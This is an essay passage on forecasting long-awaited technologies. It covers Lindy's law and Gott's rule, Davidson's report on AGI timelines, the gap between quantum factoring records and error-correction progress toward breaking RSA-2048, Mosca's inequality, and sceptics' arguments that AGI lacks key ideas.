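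Gott first used this reasoning when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. There was a 50% chance that his visit came in the middle half of the wall's lifetime, so the wall had a 50% chance of standing for another 2.7 to 24 years. The wall fell 20 years after his visit.

Ord also derives the same formula by starting from an unknown rate, as Laplace did. If the hazard rate is a constant *k*, the chance of lasting *t* years is e^(−*kt*). Averaging this over all rates from 0 up to some maximum *K* gives approximately 1/(*Kt*) when *t* is large. The chance of lasting *t* + *s* years is then approximately 1/(*K*(*t* + *s*)), and dividing this by the chance of lasting *t* years gives *t*/(*t* + *s*) again. So the expected wait can grow with the time already waited even if the true rate never changes. Ord shows that this can happen even if the true rate rises steadily,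 as long as the rise is slower than exponential and nobody knows how large the rate is.

For a technology that people have sought for seventy years, the formula gives a 12.5% chance of arrival within ten years and 30% within thirty. It also gives a 10% chance that the search will last at least another 630 years. Very long waits remain just likely enough to make the average wait infinite, so "expect another seventy years" should always mean the median.

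#### When the law misleads

Gott tested the method on plays and world leaders. On the day the *Nature* paper came out in 1993, 44 plays were running in New York, and Gott gave each one a range that should contain its remaining run with 95% probability. By 2016, Ord reports, 42 of them had closed, all within their ranges. For the 313 world leaders in power on the same day, Gott's *Space Longevity* gives a success rate of 94.55%.

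These results are less impressive than they look because the ranges are so wide. A 95% range runs from *t*/39 to 39*t*, which for a leader who has been in office for four years means five weeks to 156 years. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about politics can be right 95% of the time with ranges like these.

Ord illustrates the weakness with human lifespans. Suppose that in every year of every person's life, somebody guesses that the person will live as long again as they already have. Half of these guesses will be too high and half too low, but the method gives a five-year-old another five years and a ninety-year-old another ninety. A table of life expectancies gives much better predictions. The physicist Carlton Caves made a similar complaint about Gott's rule in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He wrote that the rule has "a grain of truth" but lacks the universal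 predictive power that Gott gave it.

Another problem is that the answer depends on what one times. In 2026 Scott Alexander applied the law to progress in AI in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, in response to people who expect rapid improvement to level off soon. He dated the current period of rapid improvement from 2019, so it had lasted seven years. For somebody who knows nothing else, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, and the chance that it lasts at least another seven is 50%.

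But a sceptic can apply the same law to the absence of AGI, which has lasted for the seventy years since the field began in 1956. Suppose seven more years of progress at the recent pace would produce AGI. Applying the law to the trend then gives at least a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, while applying it to the absence gives 7/(70 + 7), or 9%. The law gives no way to choose between these figures, because it assumes the forecaster knows only one duration, and here the forecaster knows two. Alexander recommends the law only as a default for people who don't trust any more detailed model. He says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what produces it.

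### Years or effort

Citing "seventy years of failure" means counting every year as an equal attempt. That is reasonable for the Berlin Wall, but a technology arrives because people work on it, and in a growing field most of the work is recent.

If effort has been growing by 20% a year for a long time, the total effort to date also grows by about 20% a year, so it doubles every 3.8 years (1.2³·⁸ ≈ 2). At that rate, people will do as much work on the problem in the next 3.8 years as they have done so far. The first fifty of the seventy years account for less than 3% of the work to date.

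| Yearly growth in effort over seventy years | Years until new effort equals all past effort |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 11% | 6.6 |
| 20% | 3.8 |

If Lindy's law applies to effort instead of calendar time, a problem in the fastest-growing field has an even chance of being solved within 3.8 years rather than seventy. An objector who counts only the years therefore overlooks the growth in effort. A problem that three people worked on in 1960 and 30,000 work on today has not had seventy years of effort at today's level.

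However, the calculation assumes that every year of one researcher's work is worth the same. If effort keeps growing at 20% a year, this has the strange result that more years of failure never lower the estimated chance of success. Each new year adds a fifth to the total effort, so Lindy's law gives a 17% chance of success in the next year after seventy years of failure, and would still give 17% after a thousand.

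Research also tends to get harder as the easier discoveries run out. A more cautious measure counts each 1% increase in total effort as one attempt, so once total effort is ten times as large, the same chance of success takes ten times as much new work. If effort grows at a steady rate, every year contains the same number of attempts, and all seventy years of failure again count equally. A faster-growing field still makes more attempts per year. How far growth weakens the objection therefore depends on how quickly the returns to research diminish, which is hard to measure for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

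### Davidson's forecast for AGI

The fullest attempt to forecast a technology in this way is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Tom Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Every year this person learns how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use, and that they have not yet built AGI, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI being built by the end of 2036. He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

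Laplace's rule, applied to the 64 years of failure up to 2020, gives about 20%. Davidson rejects this figure because, before anyone has tried anything, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Hardly anybody would expect that of an ambitious research project. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If each month counts as an attempt instead of each year, the chance of success within the first ten years becomes 99%.

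Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the starting point. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance for the next year is:

1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here *v* controls how quickly failure changes the forecaster's mind. Davidson usually sets it to 1, which means the forecaster starts out expecting an even chance of success within *N* − 1 years. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

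This formula makes it possible to measure how much work the failures are doing. In the table below, the last column gives the forecast of someone who starts from the same first-year chance and ignores the 64 years of failure altogether:

| Chance of AGI in the first year of trying | Yearly chance after 64 years of failure | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Chance by 2036 if the failures are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
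| 1 in 2 | 1 in 66 | 20% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 8.9% | 15% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% | 1.6% |

The sooner someone expected AGI, the more the failures should lower their estimate. Someone who expected it to take centuries should hardly change theirs. A person who gives AGI a 1.5% chance by 2036 because "people have been trying since 1956" is mistaken about the reason. Their estimate must have been very low to begin with, and 64 years of failure reduced it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Davidson concludes that the failures are a good reason not to be confident that AGI will come very soon, but can't justify a probability much below 5%.

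#### Choosing the numbers

Nearly everything then depends on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimates by comparing AGI with other goals. Eleven ambitious technologies and discoveries pursued by serious scientific fields took a median of 75 years, although a list of successes makes research look easier than it is. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Very few technologies have transformed work and society as much as AGI might, which suggests a chance below 1 in 130. Davidson calls all these arguments weak and settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

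The report also compares three ways of counting attempts. One counts calendar years and gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Another counts 1% increases in total research effort and gives 8%, because AI research had been growing unusually fast. The number of AI papers had risen by about 11% a year for two decades, while the number of US researchers in all fields had grown by 4.3% a year since 1930. At those rates, one year of AI research contains about as many attempts as two and a half years in a typical field. This means more failed attempts in the past as well as more attempts to come, but the extra future attempts matter more if AGI probably takes centuries of typical research.

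Davidson's estimate is 15% when he counts increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. That estimate depends on spending forecasts made when the largest known training run, for OpenAI's GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. He considered budgets of between $100 million and $100 billion by 2036.

The starting date matters less than one might expect. A sceptic could count the failures from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have wanted to automate their work since civilisation began. Because technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, Davidson weights each year by the amount of progress in it. The 7,000 years before 1956 are then worth only about 140 to 220 modern ones, and the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4% to about 3%. If every year counted equally, it would fall to about 0.2%. One could also start later, in 2000, roughly when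 computing power comparable to the human brain's became affordable. If AGI was out of reach before then for lack of hardware, the earlier failures are weak evidence of how hard it is now.

The goal may also be impossible, just as the letter may not be in the desk. Someone who in 1956 saw a 20% chance that it was impossible, and otherwise accepted the 1 in 300 figure, should have raised that 20% to only 23% by 2020. Someone who started with the same 20% but expected a 1 in 10 chance of success each year should have raised it to 67%.

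Davidson combined these possibilities and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Davidson added that the state of AI in 2021 might rule out AGI before 2026, which would lower the chance by 2036 to 4.6%. These estimates are now mainly a historical record of what the failures up to 2020 could justify without any knowledge of the technology itself.

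#### Critics of the method

One reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a LessWrong guide to the report, objected that there is no clear "first trial" in developing AGI. The reader also doubted that such a trial's chance of success, if it had one, would be related to the success of all later trials, and called the result "useless". Davidson has a good answer to the first point. A forecaster can start with a longer period, for example by giving AGI a 25% chance in the first hundred years, and the results are then nearly the same whether a trial lasts a month or a year.

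The second point is harder to answer. Too many of the necessary steps were missing in 1957 for anyone to build AGI, so the early failures were almost certain and should count for little as evidence. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these models, the yearly chance of success begins near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. By 2020 it was within a factor of two of the simple model's, but only because these models assume nothing about how many steps remain. Anyone who knew that five difficult steps were left, or only one, would get a very different answer.

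On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought that the forecast put AGI too far in the future. Interest in the timing of AGI has grown quickly, so most of the people who ever ask about it will probably live near the end of the wait for AGI. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, the typical person asking is only one doubling away from it. This conflicts with Gott's assumption that the present is a random moment in the wait. But the argument would have applied equally during any earlier AI boom, when interest was also growing and AGI was not one doubling away.

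The most serious limitation is that the forecast deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. With the same number of researchers and the same amount of computing power, Davidson's person in isolation would make the same forecast in 2026 whether AI systems could hold a conversation or could not form a sentence. Davidson acknowledges that how close AI is to AGI, and how fast it is approaching, may be the most important evidence. He offers the forecast as a starting point for people who will then consider that evidence.

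## Technologies that show little until a threshold is passed

The most obvious measure of what a technology can already do can be misleading. Some technologies produce almost no visible results until their components pass a certain level, after which the results improve very quickly. Quantum computing is probably the best current example.

The main worry about quantum computers is that they could break encryption. In RSA, a widely used method, each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anybody who can factor the number, meaning find those two primes, can read the user's messages. In RSA-2048, a common version, the number has 2,048 binary digits, or 617 decimal digits. Ordinary computers cannot factor numbers that large in any reasonable time, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor described a method that would let a big enough quantum computer do it.

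Sceptics reply by pointing to what quantum computers have factored so far. Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025), in *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, give the record as 15 in 2001, 21 in 2012 and a failed attempt at 35 in 2019. They matched it with a home computer design from 1981, an abacus and a dog named Scribble, who factored both 15 and 21 by barking three times. They also explain why the much larger numbers in the news don't count. In one announcement about 2,048-bit numbers, each number's two factors differed by only 2 or 6, so both were very close to its square root. The 1981 computer would need about 16.5 seconds to factor each number.

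In his conference slides *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, Gutmann draws a straight line through two quantum factoring results, 15 and 21, and finds that quantum machines might catch up with today's ordinary computers in two thousand years. The extrapolation is a joke, but he is serious about the conclusion. His summary of the talk calls the danger of quantum cryptanalysis a problem that "all the empirical evidence shows doesn't exist".

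He is right that the record is dismal. Whether that means the danger is far off depends on how the size of the numbers relates to the quality of the machines.

### How a quantum computer factors a number

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can be in a combination of the two. Each value has a number called an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability that measuring the qubit gives that value. Four qubits have sixteen amplitudes, one for each string from 0000 to 1111.

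Random ordinary bits also have a probability for every string, but amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative, so two routes to the same answer can cancel. A quantum algorithm is a series of operations, called gates, that makes the wrong answers mostly cancel and the right ones add up.

Shor's algorithm uses this to find how often a sequence repeats. To factor 15, for example:

1. Take the powers of 2 and keep only the remainder after dividing by 15. This gives 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, which repeats every four steps.
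2. Because the fourth remainder is 1, 2⁴ − 1 is a multiple of 15. It also equals (2² − 1) × (2² + 1), which is 3 × 5.
3. Find the largest factor that 15 shares with each of these two numbers. The answers are 3 and 5.

For 21 the sequence repeats every six steps, so the two numbers are 2³ − 1 = 7, which shares the factor 7 with 21, and 2³ + 1 = 9, which shares the factor 3. (Some starting numbers don't work, and then one tries another.) An ordinary computer can easily do every step except finding the length of the repeating pattern, a number that can have hundreds of digits when the number being factored is as large as RSA-2048. Shor's algorithm needs a quantum computer for that step.

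### From 15 to 21

It is natural to assume that factoring 21 is slightly harder than factoring 15. Gidney (2025), in *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, shows that it is more than a hundred times harder. Craig Gidney, who works on quantum computing at Google, counted entangling gates, which link the state of one qubit to that of another and account for most of the cost. The circuit that factored 15 in 2001 used 21 of them. His own circuit for factoring 21 needs 2,405, about 115 times as many. (The gates he lists for the first circuit add up to 18, not 21, which would make the ratio about 134.)

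Most of the work in Shor's algorithm is a series of multiplications, two for each binary digit of the number being factored. Each one multiplies by a constant, and each constant is the remainder when the square of the previous one is divided by that number. For 15, starting from 2, the eight constants are 2, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying by 1 takes no gates, so six of the eight multiplications need none. The first takes almost no gates because its input is always 1. The remaining one multiplies by 4, which the machine can do by swapping a few bits because 15 is one less than a power of 2.

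Only the second of these shortcuts works for 21. Its ten constants are 2, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16, 4, 16 and 4, so nine full multiplications remain. Each takes 41 Toffoli gates, and each of these three-qubit gates counts as six entangling gates. Gidney does not accept the 2012 factoring of 21, because the experimenters simplified the circuit using what amounts to prior knowledge of the factors. Gutmann and Neuhaus object to it for the same reason, and also to the factoring of 15.

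The extra gates matter because every gate can go wrong. Gidney (2026) says in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize* that current machines make roughly one error per thousand gates. At that rate, the chance of running without an error is 98% for 21 gates and 9% for 2,405 gates. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of gates. For one billion, the chance of no error is a decimal with more than 430,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

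### The error threshold

No plausible improvement in the hardware alone would make billions of gates run without a mistake, so a quantum computer has to correct errors as it goes. The simplest form of error correction, which also works for ordinary bits, is to store three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy flips with probability *p*, the vote goes wrong when two or three copies flip:

*P*(wrong vote) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

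When *p* is 1%, the vote is wrong only 0.03% of the time. When *p* is 60%, it is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than a single copy. Redundancy therefore reduces errors when *p* is below a threshold, here 50%, and increases them above it.

The threshold for qubits is much lower, because they are subject to a second kind of error that ordinary bits don't have, and the gates used to check for errors make errors themselves. The best-known method of correcting errors is the surface code, which spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over a grid of physical ones. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein explains in *As expensive as a plane flight* (cr.yp.to blog, 2025) that the surface code is useless when physical operations fail about 1% of the time or more, and works well when they fail less than 0.1% of the time.

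Gidney (2025) notes in *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* that, below the threshold, quadrupling the number of physical qubits squares the error rate of the logical qubit. The best surface-code experiment of 2024 had an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per round of correction. Four times as many qubits of the same quality would give 1 in a million, and sixteen times as many would give 1 in a trillion.

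Something like this has already happened in a simpler experiment. A team that began at the University of California, Santa Barbara and later moved to Google used qubits to protect a single ordinary bit, which requires correcting only one kind of error:

| Year | Qubits protecting the bit | Time until the bit had a 50% chance of being lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 9 | 0.0001 seconds |
| 2021 | 21 | 0.003 seconds |
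| 2023 | 51 | 0.3 seconds |
| 2024 | 59 | 2 hours |

Gidney explains the shape of this curve with a short formula. If *q* is the number of qubits, *λ* measures their quality and *C* is a constant, the lifetime is:

*L* = *Cλ*^*q*

Suppose *λ* stays at 2 while the number of qubits doubles every year, starting from one. After three years there are 8 qubits and *λ*^*q* is 256. After six years there are 64 qubits and *λ*^*q* is about 18 billion billion. Someone who saw only the first three years would have little idea how large *λ*^*q* would become.

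Real progress is less smooth. Most of the jump in 2024 came from a change in chip design that reduced the damage from cosmic rays, which had occasionally disabled the whole chip. Without that problem, the bit in 2023 would already have lasted too long to measure.

Gate error rates have fallen from around 10% in 1996 to around 0.1%, which took the hardware from far above the threshold for error correction to below it. The factoring record hardly moved over the same period, because long calculations need error correction even at an error rate of 0.1%, and error correction takes many more qubits than anyone had.

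### What to measure instead

Bernstein compares Gutmann's graph to a graph of landing heights that somebody might have drawn in the 1950s to show that nobody would reach the Moon. Every landing so far had been on Earth, so the line would have been flat, and extending it would have put a Moon landing thousands of years away. The Soviet probe Luna 2 hit the Moon in 1959, and Apollo 11 landed people there ten years later. Engineers needed enough power to get that far and enough control to hit the target. Graphs of power and control would have shown their progress before the graph of landing heights jumped.

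For quantum computers, the corresponding measures are the number of qubits and their reliability. Bernstein expects steady progress in both to produce a long series of factorisations of tiny numbers, then suddenly the factorisation of RSA-1024, and soon after that of RSA-2048. Bas Westerbaan, another cryptographer, warns that anyone who waits for factoring records will be too late. He thinks that by the time a quantum computer factors even a 32-bit number, one that can break real encryption will be uncomfortably close.

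A reader of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calculated that quantum computers would factor 100 in about the year 2426. Aaronson replied in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* (April 2026) that asking when somebody will factor 35 is like asking the Manhattan Project physicists in 1943 when they would produce "at least a small nuclear explosion". Someone better informed would have asked how much uranium-235 they had and how much a bomb required. Aaronson's equivalent questions for quantum computing are how accurate the gates are, where the error threshold lies and how many extra qubits error correction takes.

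Gutmann has heard this reply and thinks it is an excuse. In his slides, he mocks it as a search for any measure "where number go up" and proposes counting the conference papers with "quantum" in their titles. He has a point, since people can nearly always find some number that is improving in a failing project. He also notes that companies can announce whatever qubit count they like. A million qubits with an error rate of 2% would be no use for breaking RSA.

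A component measure is worth following if there is a well-tested theory of how it leads to the end result, including the level it has to reach. Gate errors in quantum computers meet this standard because physicists calculated the threshold for the surface code long before anyone had gates good enough to use it. The number of conference papers is a poor measure because no such theory connects it to a working technology. Several components may also have to reach their levels together, so improvement in only one of them proves little.

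There is still a good argument for judging quantum computers by factoring. In *Measuring Quantum Progress* (Computational Complexity, 2023), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argued that factoring is easy to explain, that the answers are easy to check, and that a machine that factored numbers no ordinary computer could would settle the matter. But he conceded that the machines weren't ready for the test. One of his readers compared it to judging a football team only by the round in which it left the last World Cup, which is fine for a casual fan but not for the coach.

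Factoring records for small numbers can also rise without any progress. In 2025 a group called Project 11 offered one bitcoin to whoever used a quantum computer to break the largest elliptic-curve key, another common kind of key. The winner in 2026 broke a 15-bit key. When a programmer replaced the quantum computer's output with random numbers, the program worked just as well. Gidney had warned the organisers that this would happen, because Shor's algorithm can easily solve small problems by luck.

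The comparisons with the Moon and the atomic bomb also have a weakness, because both projects succeeded. Landing heights would have been just as flat beforehand if reaching the Moon had been impossible. Gutmann says that honest quantum factoring, like faster-than-light travel, has had no successes. The end result alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but a working quantum computer follows from accepted physics, and its components are measurably approaching the required level.

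### The falling requirement

The threshold that the hardware has to reach has also fallen. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, a 2026 paper, reports that estimates of the physical qubits needed to factor RSA-2048 fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025. The paper's own estimate is about half a million. Better algorithms and error correction caused the fall, so a graph of hardware progress would not have shown it.

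Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, published the latest estimate in November 2026. They kept the hardware model that Gidney had used in 2025 and found a cheaper circuit. Other groups changed the hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) replaces the surface code with LDPC codes, which get more logical qubits out of the same number of physical ones. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) uses similarly compact codes on single atoms that lasers hold in place and move around. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) relies on a special superconducting qubit and assumes that one of the two kinds of error never happens. The last column of the table multiplies qubits by days, as a rough measure of the total work:

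| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Hardware assumed | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Surface code | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | Surface code | Under 1 million | About 5 days | 5 million |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | LDPC codes | 139,000 | 1 week | 1 million |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 million |
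| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Surface code | Under 1 million | 2.7 days | 2.7 million |

The drop from 20 million to 22,593 is not a single trend, because the rows describe different machines, some of them much harder to build. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson called the Pinnacle estimate serious work, but warned that LDPC codes require measurements linking distant qubits, which is difficult on superconducting chips. He guessed that the result might mean RSA-2048 is broken a few months sooner.

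In the three surface-code rows, which are easier to compare, the number of qubits fell at least twentyfold between 2019 and 2026, but qubit-days fell only by a factor of about two and a half. Most of the saving in qubits therefore came from running the machine for longer. The same trade of time for qubits explains the headline figure of 10,000 qubits for an elliptic-curve key. Breaking RSA-2048 with 11,000 to 14,000 atoms would take about a hundred times as long as breaking such a key, and one commenter on Aaronson's blog put the running time at 117 years.

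All of these are calculations. Another of Aaronson's readers compared this to the Wright brothers writing papers about what they could do with a better engine, instead of building an aeroplane. But a calculation that halves the number of qubits required closes the gap as much as doubling the number a laboratory has.

### What engineers had demonstrated by late 2026

Of the components, gate quality has advanced the furthest. In December 2025, Aaronson reported in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that several types of machine had two-qubit gates that were more than 99.9% accurate, at or above what error correction requires. By April 2026, Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and others had programmable machines with hundreds of qubits that could run thousands of gates.

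Error correction works on a small scale. In August 2024 Google announced a logical qubit that was more reliable than any of the physical qubits in it. Experimenters using up to 500 neutral-atom qubits have performed all the basic operations of an error-corrected computer. They have also trapped more than 6,000 atoms in a single array, although such an array is not yet a computer. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalises the algorithm's attack on RSA-2048 in a language that lets a computer check every step of the proof.

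What is missing is scale. Sharma and Lau's smaller circuit needs 1,450 logical qubits and about three billion Toffoli gates. Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* sets a more modest goal of 100 logical qubits running 100,000 gates, and describes even that as well beyond any experiment so far. Nobody is known to have run Shor's algorithm with full error correction, even to factor 15. In *Before we start on quantum* and the older posts collected with it, Aaronson (2026) calls that milestone a "live possibility" before the 2028 US presidential election.

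### Reasons it might never work

Some sceptics argue from physics rather than the record. In 2018 the physicist Mikhail Dyakonov objected that a machine with 1,000 qubits would have to control 2¹⁰⁰⁰ continuous quantities, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Bernstein replied that a laptop holding 1,000 random bits also has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ probabilities, and nobody thinks the laptop has to handle them one by one. Dyakonov also wrote that nobody had ever discussed how precise the operations needed to be. He withdrew this claim within about a week, after readers pointed him to papers that discussed it.

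Dyakonov also used a version of the objection. He said that for the past 20 years, experts had been promising useful quantum computers within 5 to 30 years. When Bernstein asked for an example, Dyakonov cited a 2002 research roadmap, which described its 2012 target as "a desired outcome, not a prediction".

The usual calculations assume that errors in different qubits are mostly independent. The mathematician Gil Kalai conjectured in 2013 that in any complicated quantum state the errors become synchronised, so that many qubits fail together and the majority vote fails too. If so, the error rate of a logical qubit can't fall below some floor, however many extra qubits are added. Bernstein objects that Kalai never explains what would cause this, or why the same thing doesn't happen to the error correction in Wi-Fi. But the Google experiment of 2024 doesn't refute the conjecture, because Kalai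 never said how high the floor is.

Aaronson has argued that machines with hundreds of qubits have now run thousands of gates without any sign of new physics. Gidney, who expects quantum computers to work, cautioned him about relying on this. In a Google paper, cosmic rays created an error floor of about one in a million in experiments with ordinary bits. The paper's surface-code experiment had an error rate of about one in a thousand, which would have made that floor very hard to notice. An unknown obstacle of a similar size could go unnoticed in the same way, so the experiments so far are a weak test for one. Gidney will declare victory over Kalai when logical operations fail only once in a trillion times, which he thinks has a better than 90% chance of happening before 2030.

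Other sceptics have named a specific limit. In a comment on Aaronson's July 2026 post *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, one reader described the physicist Tim Palmer's rival to standard quantum theory, in which the advantage of algorithms like Shor's stops growing at 1,000 perfect qubits or fewer. Experiments could test this within about five years. In the same discussion, the philosopher Amit Hagar declined to bet either way because he thought the assumptions about noise should be checked rather than taken for granted. Aaronson replied that when a well-tested theory strongly predicts a result, it is a mistake to treat the question as wide open until somebody does the experiment.

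### What the missing factorisation does show

The factoring record in 2026 would be tiny whether a quantum computer breaks RSA-2048 in 2035 or none ever works, so the record is little evidence for either outcome (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Error rates are much better evidence, because they will stop falling at some point if Kalai is right, however many qubits engineers add, and will keep falling if he is wrong.

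The record is more useful for ruling out the near future. If a quantum computer were going to break RSA-2048 in 2027, similar machines would probably already be running error-corrected programs on hundreds of logical qubits. None has appeared in public, which is strong evidence against 2027, weaker evidence against 2030 and almost no evidence against 2035. Their absence is therefore a better objection than the lack of a quantum factorization of 21.

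Even that argument covers only public machines. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had an $80 million programme that included quantum attacks, and Bernstein's median guess is that secret projects are three years ahead of public ones. Researchers have also begun to hold back details. In March 2026 Google announced a more efficient circuit for breaking elliptic-curve encryption and published a proof that it exists, but withheld the circuit itself.

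### Mosca's inequality

As with Russell's aliens, the arrival date matters only relative to how long preparation takes. The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this into an inequality for encryption, which also counts how long the data must stay secret. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to switch to encryption that quantum computers can't break, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break the present kind. There is a problem if:

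*x* + *y* > *z*

The secrecy period *x* matters because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years (*x*), the hospital needs five years to switch encryption (*y*), and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption is ten years away (*z*). Then *x* + *y* exceeds *z* by five years, so the hospital is already five years late. If it starts switching at the beginning of 2027, it will still be sending records under the old encryption at the end of 2031. Those records should stay secret until the end of 2041, but an eavesdropper could read them from the end of 2036.

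A bank that uses encryption only to prove who is giving an order has no old secrets to protect, so its *x* is 0. With the same *y* and *z*, it has five years to spare. Gutmann's argument here is stronger than the one he makes with his graph. He asks how much of today's traffic anyone will want to read in thirty years, and cites a German government study that estimated recovering a single 2,048-bit key would take 100 days and €4 million of electricity. For most messages *x* is close to zero, and few of the rest would be worth that price.

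*A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026) shows how much plans for switching to new encryption depend on *z*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, had planned around a 2035 deadline, which left time to redesign systems for the bulkier signatures that the new methods need. He changed his mind in spring 2026, after two Google security specialists set a deadline of 2029. If *z* is only three years, even a system that could switch overnight has already exposed any secret that must last longer than that. Valsorda thinks the right question is whether anyone can be sure that a code-breaking machine will not exist by 2030.

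In 2015, Mosca estimated a 1 in 7 chance that somebody would break RSA-2048 by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. As of December 2026, no public machine has come close. That doesn't discredit his forecast, which gave a 6 in 7 chance that nobody would break it by 2026. If nothing else has changed, ruling out a break by 2026 lowers his estimate for 2031 from 50% to about 42%.

The estimated number of qubits needed has dropped and error correction has started to work, but the largest demonstrations are still far short of 1,450 logical qubits. Aaronson says he can't rule out a code-breaking machine within three or four years, but that anyone nearly certain of one within three to five years is overconfident. On Mosca's updated figure, a bank that starts a five-year switch in January 2027 has a 42% chance of finishing too late. Even if that figure is ten times too high, the chance is still about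 4%.

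## Arguing from a missing ability or a missing idea

Physicists can say what a quantum computer needs before it can break RSA-2048. Nobody can say the same about AGI, because there is no accepted theory of general intelligence. Sceptics therefore tend to pick out something that people have and AI systems don't, such as the ability to form new concepts, and argue like this:

1. AGI needs X.
2. Present AI systems lack X.
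3. Nobody knows how to give them X.
4. Therefore AGI is far away.

The argument still needs a further premise, that X will take a long time to find, and much of the disagreement is about that.

### What the sceptics think is missing

TsviBT (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, makes one of the most careful cases of this kind. He thinks AGI would kill everyone, so he is not playing down the danger. He objects that people who expect AGI within ten years neglect projects that would only produce results in twenty or fifty.

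He thinks AGI will require several major ideas about intelligence, as important as probability or gradient descent (the method neural networks use to learn from their errors). He believes, though without great confidence, that some of these ideas are still missing. In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next ten to fifteen years and a median date of about 2075, and warned that these were rough guesses.

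Much of the essay criticises other people's reasons for expecting AGI sooner. Some say they can't see any obstacles left. TsviBT replies that a bridge stands because engineers know how to make it bear weight, and that seeing no obstacles is no substitute for such knowledge. Others say AI needs only one more ingredient, such as self-play, and that researchers already have it, since the program AlphaZero mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. He answers that AlphaZero is one useful example of self-play, not the whole method, and that evolution and human children use a far richer kind.

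He also distrusts fluent text. A person who talks sensibly about an abstract branch of mathematics can usually recognise the same structures in a new setting and adapt them. That inference fails for a language model, because its makers have trained it on tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by existing data. TsviBT thinks people draw only one of the two conclusions they should draw when a machine does something impressive, which are partly that the machine is more intelligent than they thought and partly that the task needs less intelligence than they thought.

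TsviBT set out the argument in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, who had started at about a 50% chance of AGI by 2029. General intelligence probably needs several algorithmic ideas. A computer doesn't contain those ideas by default, and there is no strong evidence that researchers have most of them. A forecaster should therefore spread the probability of AGI over a long period. This argues against confidence that AGI is near, but it doesn't justify confidence that AGI is far. In a later comment on his own essay, TsviBT wrote that anybody who gives AGI less than a 0.05% chance by 2029 is also overconfident, unless they know something decisive that he doesn't.

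By that standard, Yarrow, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, is overconfident. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, which Yarrow published in November 2025, puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below 0.1%. A footnote lowers it to well below 0.02% by the end of 2034. In another post that month, Yarrow listed six research problems that somebody must solve first:

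- Hierarchical planning: breaking a task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones still.
- Continual learning: learning all the time, instead of stopping when training ends.
- Learning from video as well as language models learn from text.
- Data efficiency: learning from a few examples instead of thousands.
- Generalisation: coping with situations unlike those in the training data.
- Reliability: being right 99.999% of the time where people are, and not just 90%.

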